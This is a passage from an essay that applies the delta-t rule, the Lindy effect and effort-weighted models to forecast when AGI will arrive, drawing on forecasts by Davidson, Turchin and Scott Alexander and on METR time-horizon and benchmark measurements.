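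Critics object to both the evidence and the definitions. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) quotes a reply by Valerio Capraro, who wrote with Gary Marcus and Walter Quattrociocchi that doing well on benchmarks is different from coping with something new. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who said after the release of Astra that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. It also quotes Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, who does not think Astra is AGI, because she sees no definition stable enough to judge it by.

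AGI Society checked Astra against tests researchers have proposed over the decades and found that nobody had tried some of them on it. One, by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, has ten very different tasks, and success at eight would count as strong evidence of generality.

OpenAI has not settled the matter either. When asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Greg Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". So the search could also end without a clear result if people stop caring whether any system counts as AGI.

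Demis Hassabis still treats the goal as unmet. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects a system with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities in two to three years. The delta-t rule with a 1956 start gives a 4% chance of AGI within three years. The two forecasts differ, but both are about the same future event, which Sloan would say has already happened.

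A forecaster can avoid part of this dispute by fixing a definition first, but that exposes another weakness in the rule. Some definitions of AGI require a system to do *most* intellectual work as well as people, and others require it to do *all* such work. Researchers have arguably sought both since 1956, so the rule gives each a 12.5% chance of arriving by 2036. Any system that can do all intellectual work can also do most of it, so the two chances can be equal only if researchers have no chance of reaching the easier goal by 2036 and missing the harder one.

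This is hard to believe because easier versions of a goal usually come first. In March 2025, researchers at UC San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. Machines had reached Turing's 1950 version of the goal while many people thought AGI was still some way off.

### The same odds for any goal

The rule also gives the same odds to unrelated goals of the same age. Davidson points out that Laplace's rule would make the same predictions if we replaced "AGI" with "building a ladder to the moon" or "touching a goat". The argument seems to prove too much, since it works equally well for all three.

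A reader of the 2015 blog post raised this objection with real examples, asking whether, by the same reasoning, we should give a 75% chance that someone will solve the problems of the EmDrive by 2057 and that we will have seasteading (permanent communities at sea) by 2117. The EmDrive is a proposed engine that would push a spacecraft without expelling anything, which would violate the conservation of momentum. In reply, a commenter defended the rule for cases where people are clearly trying to create something physically possible, which includes seasteading, but allowed that the EmDrive might turn out to be impossible.

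The restriction is sensible but doesn't go far enough, because physically possible goals range from touching a goat to building a city on Mars, and the rule treats them all alike. The rule also gives strange results early in a search. A year after the Dartmouth workshop, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within another year and a 91% chance within another ten. Davidson gets the same 91% from Laplace's rule for the first ten years of research, and rejects it because ambitious technological projects rarely succeed so fast.

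On the other hand, identical odds are sometimes reasonable. Someone who knows only that two goals have gone unmet for seventy years has no reason to give them different odds. A 12.5% chance could be roughly right for seventy-year-old goals as a group, even if some are about to be met and others are hopeless.

The record of mathematical conjectures supports this a little. Hisano and Sornette estimated that conjectures are settled at a constant rate of 1% a year. At that rate, a seventy-year-old conjecture has about a 10% chance of being settled within ten years, close to the delta-t figure. But younger conjectures have the same chance, so if searches for AGI behaved like searches for proofs, forecasts based on the 2012 and 2017 start dates would be much too early.

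The usual reply to the objection is that the argument provides only a starting point. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began and has since heard only how much effort goes into it each year and that nobody has built AGI yet. This person needs some forecast, and can revise it after coming out and seeing what AI systems can do. On this view, it does not matter that touching a goat and building AGI start with the same odds, because we have overwhelming evidence that touching a goat is easy.

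The Riemann hypothesis shows how far other evidence can move a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Their forecast was nine years too late, whereas the delta-t median of 2191 was 165 years too late. This is one case, and people remember it because the proof came early, but the forecasters' extra information clearly moved them in the right direction.

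The starting point matters less when the other evidence is strong. Suppose two forecasters, one starting from 12.5% and the other from 42%, see evidence that is 20 times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it will not. The first should move to 74% and the second to 93%. Both now think AGI will probably arrive by 2036, although the second is still much more confident.

The reply works only if the evidence used to revise the forecast played no part in choosing the starting point. A forecaster who dates the search from 2017 because transformers have been so successful, and then raises the forecast again for the same reason, counts that evidence twice.

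## Forecasts of AGI made from elapsed time

People apply the delta-t rule and the Lindy effect to AGI more often in blog posts and comment threads than in print. The forecasters Davidson and Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to humanity's survival, both calculated forecasts by counting from the 1950s, then set them aside for another method. The blogger Scott Alexander counts from much later dates and relies on the resulting forecasts.

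### Counting from the 1950s

Turchin wrote *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival* in 2015, when AI research was 65 years old, counting from 1950. The post gives a 50% chance of AI by 2080 and a 95% chance within 1,300 years. The delta-t rule puts the 95% point at 19 times the age, or 1,235 years, so the arithmetic is right apart from some rounding. Turchin admits that the prediction is vague and sums it up as AI almost certainly arriving within a thousand years, which few people would dispute.

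The 2015 forecast implied a 14% chance that AGI would arrive by 2026 and an 86% chance that it would not. If Jensen Huang is right that it has arrived, the outcome was mildly surprising under the rule.

Turchin doubted that he was looking at AI research at a random moment, because he could not have used the rule before Gott published it in 1993. His moment could be random only within the years since then, which is a reason to count from 1993. In 2015, counting from then would have given a median arrival date of 2037, but it would have ignored the earlier failures.

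Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, repeats the calculation with a 1951 start. The figures date from 2018, 67 years into the search, so the median is another 67 years later, in 2085. Turchin calls this way of predicting AI "even more speculative" than the one before it, but finds the date surprisingly close to 2062, the median in a survey of AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues. The two dates are 23 years apart, and agreement this loose is easy to get because the rule's 50% interval in 2018 ran from 2040 to 2219.

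The journal *Futures* published an earlier version of the paper in 2019. Turchin says reviewers had recommended removing the specific dates in case they encouraged governments to pursue AI. Both the post and the paper also weight each year by how much research was done in it, which makes the forecast decades earlier.

In 2018, 62 years after the Dartmouth workshop, the rule gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within another 62 years. Dividing 50% by 62 gives an average of 0.81% a year, but this is only half the chance for the first year, because the rule puts more of the probability early. It gives 1.6% for the first year and 0.4% for the sixty-second.

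Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, treating each year since 1956 as a failed trial. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year was 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 20%. The delta-t rule also gives 20% (16/80).

Davidson rejected this figure because Laplace's rule makes early success far too likely. Davidson instead estimated the first-year chance by looking at other ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field was trying to build, and at technologies that transformed work and society. These comparisons suggested a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Davidson preferred 1 in 300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, mainly because it also includes the effects of researchers and computing power.

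All the calendar-year forecasts can be converted into a chance of AGI by 2036.

| Forecast | Start | Age at the time | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin's 2015 post | 1950 | 65 years | 24% |
| Turchin's 2018 figures | 1951 | 67 years | 21% |
| Davidson, Laplace's rule | 1956 | 64 years | 20% |
| Davidson, first-year chance of 1 in 300 | 1956 | 64 years | 4% |
| Delta-t rule in 2026 | 1956 | 70 years | 12.5% |
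| First-year chance of 1 in 300, in 2026 | 1956 | 70 years | 2.6% |

The long failure to build AGI has very little effect on Davidson's low figure. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, seventy years without success reduce the annual chance only to 1 in 370. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mainly on an expectation, from before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Seventy years of failure is therefore weak evidence for skepticism, unless the skeptic started with a first-year chance as high as Laplace's rule gives.

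### One more paradigm

Some skeptics think AGI is far off because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, cannot become AGI without a new paradigm, or basic approach. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is necessary, but denies that this makes AGI distant.

Alexander first asks how new the approach would have to be. He lists the main advances that led to LLMs and treats them as an evolutionary tree, in which AGI and LLMs will share an ancestor. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. On his reading of two well-known skeptics, the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks deep learning without LLMs may be enough, and Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. The missing advance might then be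 about as large as the transformer, or as large as deep learning itself.

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, and deep learning, which Alexander dates from 2010, was sixteen. He uses the version of the Lindy effect in which the median remaining time equals the age, so the median wait is nine years for an advance as large as the transformer and sixteen for one as large as deep learning. The chance reaches 25% after a third of those times, which he gives as three and five years. People who expect LLMs themselves to become AGI think it will take about that long.

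The arithmetic is correct. The same calculation for each advance on his list from 1967 onward looks like this.

| Last advance of the size needed | Year | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 2022 | 16 months | 4 years |
| The transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years |
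| The multilayer perceptron, an early layered neural network | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years |

The forecast depends mostly on how large an advance the skeptic thinks is missing. Someone who thinks AI needs an idea as fundamental as the multilayer perceptron has no reason to accept a 25% chance within five years.

Alexander is forecasting the next large advance, so he can reasonably count from 2017, when the last one arrived. Counting from 2017 would be a mistake if he were dating the whole search for AGI, because that year marks only the latest promising method. His step from the next advance to AGI is weaker.

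### From the next advance to AGI

If the transformer was not enough for AGI, as the skeptics assume, the next advance of that size might not be enough either. The delta-t rule can't be used to estimate how long two advances would take, because the age returns to zero when the first one arrives, and the rule would then predict the second immediately. Assuming that advances arrive at a constant rate gives a more sensible answer. If the chance of at least one advance within three years is 25%, the chance of at least two in that time is about 3%, and the chance of at least two takes ten years to reach 25%.

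The problem an advance solves also matters, as well as its size. A skeptic may think LLMs lack something specific, such as the ability to keep learning after training. The next advance could be as important as the transformer and still leave that problem unsolved.

Alexander's list includes only ideas that led to today's LLMs, so it leaves out approaches that once looked just as promising, such as expert systems. This has a limited effect on his forecast, because the rule uses only the date of the last large enough advance. But the rule ignores the gaps between advances, and on his list 43 years separate the multilayer perceptron from deep learning. If those were the only two advances of that size in the seventy years since the first neural networks, they came once every 35 years on average. At that rate, the chance of another within five years is 13%, about half of Alexander's figure, and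 the median wait is 24 years.

Alexander could reply that far fewer people were working on AI during most of those years. He also thinks the growing number of researchers makes the Lindy forecast an upper bound on the wait.

Relying on hindsight can also make the forecast too late. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and few people outside the field would have called the transformer revolutionary in 2018. An equally important idea from 2024 or 2025 might not be recognizable yet. The last recognized advance will usually be several years old, even if there have been later ones.

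Those five years are also a problem for the forecast if the next idea takes as long to mature. Alexander answers that most of the time went into building larger models, and that AI companies now have enough computing power to train a new kind of model at full size quickly. Turchin offers some support, noting that most of the ideas researchers were testing in deep learning had been well known since at least the 1990s, when computers were too weak to try them. But Alexander's answer holds only if the new method runs well on the computers companies have bought for the old one. If the new method needed another five years to mature, a 25% chance of finding it within three years would mean a 25% chance of AGI within eight.

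Alexander also expects that if LLMs stop improving, AI companies will spend a few months trying new-paradigm proposals they already have. This fits poorly with the rest of his argument. If the right idea already exists, the wait for it depends on when companies decide to look, and we can't estimate it from the time since the transformer.

These objections weaken the forecast without making it negligible. Suppose an advance has an even chance of being enough for AGI and needs five years to mature. For AGI to arrive within ten years, the advance has to come in the next five. The rule gives a 36% chance that an advance as large as the transformer comes in that time, and a 24% chance for one as large as deep learning. Halving these figures gives an 18% or 12% chance of AGI within ten years, compared with 12.5% from the plain count from 1956.

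Alexander was answering people who think AGI is too far away to worry about. A chance of this size is enough to answer them, but it doesn't show that AGI is near. By the same rule, the next advance as large as the transformer has a 25% chance of taking more than 27 years, and the next one as large as deep learning has a 25% chance of taking more than 48. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, another post from May 2026, he applies the Lindy effect to the trend in AI progress instead of to the wait for a new idea.

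### Our place in human history

A skeptic could use the delta-t rule just as directly. Counted from 1956, the rule gives an 87.5% chance that AGI will not arrive within ten years, and a 25% chance that it will take more than 210. No prominent skeptic seems to have published a forecast like this. The closest argument, in Freddie deBoer's essay *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, starts from the age of our species instead of the age of AI research.

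DeBoer assumes that humans will exist for 300,000 years in total, most of which have already passed. A 100-year lifetime is a tiny share of that, so he thinks it very unlikely that any of us will live through the most important period in human history, though many people who write about AI expect us to. He accepts that special times exist, but asks for extraordinary evidence from anyone who claims to be in one. He gives no date for AGI.

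Replying in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Alexander first corrects deBoer's arithmetic, since 100 years is 0.03% of 300,000 years, not 0.33%. He mainly objects that calendar time is the wrong measure. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over time, but the number of great playwrights depends on how many people are alive, and about 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Inventions depend on economic and technological progress, and he guesses that there is a 15% chance that the greatest single advance so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. Changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions have happened twice, so he doubles this to get a chance of about 30% that another will happen within a lifetime.

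The 15% is a rough guess, but the conclusion also holds in calendar time. The Industrial Revolution began about 260 years ago, so the delta-t rule gives a 24% chance of a comparable change in the next eighty years. DeBoer's figure is much lower because he asks about the single most important period and spreads the probability evenly over all of prehistory. Neither estimate is specifically about AGI, and Alexander says observations of the world should quickly override a prior like his.

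In *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument*, Gwern (2025) uses the rule to predict "long AI timelines", but as a joke. The doomsday argument holds that humanity will probably not last very long, because otherwise we would be among the first people ever to live. Gwern counts 44 mentions of it on LessWrong in the forum's first sixteen years, and calculates an even chance that the mentions will stop by 2041. The calculation is correct, but people could stop mentioning the argument for many reasons unrelated to human extinction. A reader of Turchin's 2015 post asked whether the whole method was "just a nerdy version of numerology".

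Two physicists have used a related idea to argue about intelligent machines, but not about when AGI will arrive. Gott wrote in 1997 that anyone who expects such machines to secure our lineage a billion-year future should ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine?" If these machines will vastly outnumber humans, a randomly chosen intelligent being would almost certainly be one of them. In *It Is Easy To Predict The Future*, Bousso (2015) similarly argues that a much larger or longer-lived civilization of thinking machines is very unlikely to replace us, because we would then be among the first intelligent beings on Earth. Both arguments assume that we are a random draw from a group that includes machines, which is doubtful if machines have no experiences. Even if the arguments work, they limit only how numerous or long-lasting the machines will be. Researchers could build AGI next year without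 making us unusual, as long as the machines stayed few or did not last.

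## What changes when effort is growing

Forecasts that count from 1956 treat every year alike, but AI researchers do far more work in a year now than they did in 1960. If success depends on work, a year without AGI in the 1960s is weak evidence of how hard the goal is, and the next ten years will contain much more research than any previous decade. According to this objection, forecasters should therefore count the amount of research done instead of years.

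The delta-t rule can be applied to effort instead of time, because its derivation works for any quantity that accumulates. Ord notes that a version of the Lindy effect could relate the number of people who have bought an album so far to the number who will buy it later. The doomsday argument already uses births instead of years, and Turchin's 2015 post, *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, does the same for AI research.

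### Counting work instead of years

Suppose the archivist looking for a letter has opened 900 boxes in 900 days, does not know how large the archive is, and now hires nine assistants. The delta-t rule gives an even chance of finding the letter within another 900 days if it is applied to days, but within 90 days if it is applied to boxes, because ten people will open the next 900 boxes in that time.

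Let E be all the work researchers have done on AGI so far. The temporal Copernican principle becomes the assumption that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the total work the search will take. The chance that AGI needs at least Y × E more work is then 1/(1 + Y).

If the work done each year has long been growing exponentially at rate g, the running total grows at the same rate and reaches E × e^(gt) after t years. The chance that the goal is still unmet by then is the old total divided by the new one:

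E / (E × e^(gt)) = e^(−gt)

This is the survival function for a constant hazard rate of g. The median wait is ln 2 / g, the time effort takes to double. If effort doubles every five years, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, 75% within ten and 94% within twenty.

The hazard rate is constant because two changes cancel out. As work accumulates without success, AGI looks harder and the chance of success per unit of work falls, but the amount of work per year rises in the same proportion. The Lindy effect therefore disappears, and the median date moves one year later with every year that passes without AGI.

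The start date also matters much less when effort is growing. If effort doubles every five years, 71% of the work since 1956 was done after the transformer appeared in 2017. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 75% if the search began in 1956 and 81% if it began in 2017. Counting years instead of effort gives 12.5% and 53%.

These forecasts are too short about as often as they are too long when counted by units of work, but they are very unbalanced when counted by years. Suppose AGI arrives in 2036, and someone has predicted "five more years" every year since 1956. The prediction was too short for the first 75 years and too long only for the last five. But about half of all the work falls in those last five years, so if every researcher made the prediction once for each year of work, about half of the predictions would be too short.

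Whether this is reassuring depends on whether the forecaster resembles a randomly chosen AI researcher. Turchin did no actual work on AI, and he listed that as a possible flaw in the argument.

### Turchin's effort-weighted forecast

Turchin measured effort by counting AI publications. According to the figures in the 2015 post, their number at least doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, then grew by about 50% every five years until 2010. Turchin estimated a doubling time of five to ten years and settled on five because of the recent boom in neural networks. This gave AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2020 and a 95% chance by about 2035, if AI is possible and the growth continues. Turchin noted that the result fit other predictions, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029.

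The forecast's median date was 2020, and hardly anyone thinks that AGI existed by then. But the forecast also implied a 22% chance that AGI would still not exist after eleven years, in 2026. If publications had kept growing at the slower rate of 1995 to 2010, when they doubled every eight and a half years, that chance would have been 41%. Neither figure is low enough to refute the forecast.

The wait for AGI is still some evidence against measuring it by effort. Turchin's other forecast, which counted calendar years from 1950, gave an 86% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2026. If AGI has not arrived, the evidence favors counting years over counting work, by about 4 to 1. If Jensen Huang is right that AGI arrived in 2026, the evidence favors counting work, because the effort-weighted forecast gave that year about a 3% chance and the calendar forecast about 1%.

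A forecast of the same kind made in 1965 would have done worse. At the growth rates Turchin cites, the amount of AI research rose at least 64-fold between 1965 and 1995, so someone who measured the search by research in 1965 would have given AGI less than a 2% chance of taking more than thirty years. Defenders of the method can answer that 1965 was unusually early in the search by that measure, and that few researchers were working then, so few could have made this mistake.

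The number of publications is also a doubtful measure of effort. One reader of the post searched a database for papers on machine learning and pattern recognition, and suggested that growth might already be slowing. Another wondered how much of this was due to researchers relabeling their work, for example as "deep learning". Counting papers gives a minor paper the same weight as a major one.

### When discoveries get harder

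Even a perfect measure of effort might not measure progress. Another of Turchin's readers objected that there were more publications, "but they're on less revolutionary things". This reader argued that when AI was young, a few people quickly made many breakthroughs because the easy ones were still available, and this made everyone too optimistic.

Suppose every tenfold increase in total effort brings the same amount of progress, so that progress grows with the logarithm of total effort. If total effort grows as e^(gt), its logarithm is gt, and progress is the same every year because the growth in effort exactly offsets the growth in difficulty. Each of the past seventy years has then brought equal progress, and applying the delta-t rule to progress gives a chance of x/(x + 70) that AGI arrives within the next x years. This is the same as the original forecast, which has a median of seventy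 more years.

Computer chips have followed roughly this pattern. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles on a steady schedule, but keeping this up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, according to a report on AI in science by OpenAI (2026).

Scott Alexander thinks most fields work this way. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that later advances are harder to find but fields also gain researchers, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. He expects AI to move faster because its number of researchers has grown at a pace unprecedented for a scientific field, though he gives no figure for this growth. If progress is logarithmic, his conclusion requires the number of researchers to be growing by a larger percentage each year than it used to, not just to be large.

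Returns could also diminish more gently. If doubling progress takes four times the work and work doubles every five years, the median wait is ten years instead of five.

Effort may also have grown more slowly than exponentially. If annual effort rises by the same amount each year, total effort grows with the square of time. The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived ten years from now is then (70/80)², or 77%. Ord's model gives the same forecast when the hazard rate rises in proportion to time and its scale is unknown.

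| Assumption | Chance of AGI within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Equal progress every year | 12.5% | 70 years |
| Hazard rate proportional to time | 23% | 29 years |
| Effort doubles every five years, and doubling progress takes four times the work | 50% | 10 years |
| Effort doubles every five years, and progress is proportional to it | 75% | 5 years |

Growth in effort matters less to a forecaster who starts out expecting AGI to be hard. Davidson accounted for it and still put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%.

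### If growth slows down

Turchin's forecast assumes that effort keeps growing exponentially. That growth could stop long before anyone builds AGI, but the forecast for the next few years does not depend heavily on it. If effort has been doubling every five years, researchers working at today's pace would take 7.2 years to match all past work on AI. So if annual effort stayed at its present level, the median wait would rise from five years to 7.2, and the chance of AGI within ten years would fall from 75% to 58%.

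The long-range forecast would change much more. If growth continues, AGI has a 95% chance of arriving within 22 years. If effort stays level, reaching the same probability takes 137 years, because the hazard rate then falls with time, as it does under the ordinary delta-t rule. A collapse in funding, as in the AI winters, would make the wait even longer.

### Shulman's argument from computing power

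Computing power has grown much faster than publications. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has argued in an interview that this growth gives each year now an unusually high chance of producing AGI. Nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs, but developers are now moving through the possible amounts about four times as fast as they did for most of the history of AI. If AGI is equally likely to need any of the next several orders of magnitude, each year has about four times the chance of success it would have had at the old pace.

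We can combine this with the delta-t rule by counting orders of magnitude of computing power instead of years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers have spent more. If the faster growth began in 2010, the sixteen years since count as 64 at the old pace, which makes the search 118 years old instead of seventy. The next ten years count as forty, so the chance of AGI in that time is 40/(118 + 40), or 25%, and the median wait is about thirty calendar years.

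Applying the rule to the amount of computing power rather than its logarithm gives much more extreme forecasts. The growth rates in this table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| What the forecaster counts | Growth per year | Median wait for AGI | Chance within one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years | 33% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 60% |
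| Cost of training | 3.5-fold | 7 months | 71% |
| Computing power used in training | 5-fold | 5 months | 80% |

The forecast in the last row has, in effect, already failed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the leading language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Someone who used the rule this way in 2020 would have put the chance that AGI would need at least this much at about 1 in 10,000. So computing power can stand in for progress only if its returns diminish steeply, as they do in Shulman's argument.

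A skeptic can reply to Shulman that his argument works only if everything AGI needs is growing this fast. If AGI also requires several deep ideas about intelligence, progress may be limited by the number of original thinkers, which has grown much less than computing power. Many new AI researchers think along similar lines and spend their time scaling up or adapting existing methods. If each idea depends on the one before it, adding people also does little to speed up progress. A forecaster who accepts these points has a reason to go back to measuring the search in years.

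Shulman also argues that, with enough computing power, developers could find AGI by running something like evolution on a computer. This would reduce the need for deep ideas, but perhaps not remove it. An artificial evolution that produces interesting results might be very hard to design, and natural evolution took a long time.

Growth in training compute may also slow soon. Epoch AI estimates that the time developers spend training each leading model has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Developers are likely to reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

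Money also limits how fast effort can grow. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Leading companies can grow this fast partly because they are taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI says this may stop being possible within a few years, and that spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year. If the companies' computing power then grew only as fast as chip sales do now, the 25% chance of AGI within ten years would fall to about 17%.

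### When AI does the research

AI systems now do some of the work in AI research, so the number of human researchers understates the effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total was below the human total. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the same trend by what the usage would cost at public prices.

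If agents caused the whole field's annual effort to double every year from now on, instead of every five years, the effort-weighted median would drop from five years to 2.6. But an hour of an agent's time is not worth an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The company also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its usage figures, because computing power and the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks.

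A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), shows that the agents are much better at some tasks than others. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they completed, without help, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. If research needs all of these tasks, the ones agents do worst limit how much the rest can speed it up.

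The best evidence about progress itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. After studying Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

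In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much extra labor it takes to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easier discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

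On this estimate, a tenfold increase in labor only doubles the pace, and labor has to keep growing to maintain that pace. A forecaster who counted agents' hours as research without adjusting for this would expect AGI much too soon.

METR's estimate measures progress, so it can go into the forecast directly. If every year from now on brings twice as much progress as a year used to, the next ten years count as twenty. The chance of AGI within ten years rises from 12.5% to 20/90, or 22%, and the median wait falls from 70 years to 35. The low and high ends of METR's range give chances of 14% and 29%. These figures assume that the whole field speeds up as much as Anthropic has. They also treat Anthropic's earlier pace as typical of the years since 1956, although it was probably faster than the field's average over that period.

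The forecast changes much more if the acceleration compounds, with each generation of AI speeding up research on the next. If the pace doubled again every year, the median wait would be less than five years. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter constraint as agents take over more of the other work.

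## What changes when progress can be measured

Gott derived the delta-t rule for people who know only a thing's age, and anyone who follows AI knows much more than that about the search for AGI. Similarly, someone who has seen the café's bank statements would not forecast its closing date from its six years in business. Caves thinks that watching a thing develop is usually worth more than formulating a careful prior, because current information is "more cogent than prior information for predicting the future". The same objection applies to an epistemic Lindy effect, which depends on the forecaster's ignorance.

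Gott partly accepts this, since he lets lifespan records override his rule. He thinks the rule may be the best we can do where no such records exist, as with other intelligent species. Nobody has records of other searches for AGI either, but researchers have been measuring progress in this one.

### Asking because AI is advancing

Gott would not apply his rule at a wedding, which comes at the start of a marriage, but he would apply it to a couple already married when his paper came out, such as Prince Charles and Princess Diana. With AGI, the worry is that people are asking near the end of the search. Relatives who hurry to a hospital because a patient is getting worse do not arrive at a random point in the patient's life. Similarly, if people ask about AGI because AI is advancing fast, and fast advances tend to come shortly before success, then they are asking late in the search and the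 rule's dates will be too distant.

Fast advances may not mean that success is near. Two earlier waves of enthusiasm, in Herbert Simon's day and during the boom in expert systems, faded without producing AGI. After two failures, Laplace's rule of succession, applied to waves instead of years, gives the present wave a 1 in 4 chance of success. If this wave ends within ten years, that is twice the 12.5% that the delta-t rule gives for the same period. Counting five earlier waves instead of two would lower the chance to 1 in 7, or 14%.

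So attention alone is weak evidence that AGI is near. Benchmark results are better evidence because they are the closest thing we have to a direct measure of AI's progress.

### What the measurements show

The best-known measurement comes from METR, which rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. For each model, METR fits a curve of the form

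log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

Each doubling of the task length therefore lowers the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success) by the same amount, b. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. It measures difficulty, not how long the AI works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

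| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The last figure comes from a new version of the measurement, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on November 20. The new version includes longer and more open-ended tasks, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the others. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the previous version, also estimated tenfold growth per year, up from about threefold per year before 2024.

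Other tests have gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved even faster than people expected. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, in March 2026. At the time, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026.

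### What benchmarks leave out

These results show fast progress, but they don't show how much further AI has to go. METR's scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It replaces the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

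Long horizons are hard to measure because few tasks are long enough and METR often has to estimate how long people would take to complete them. Until the November update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

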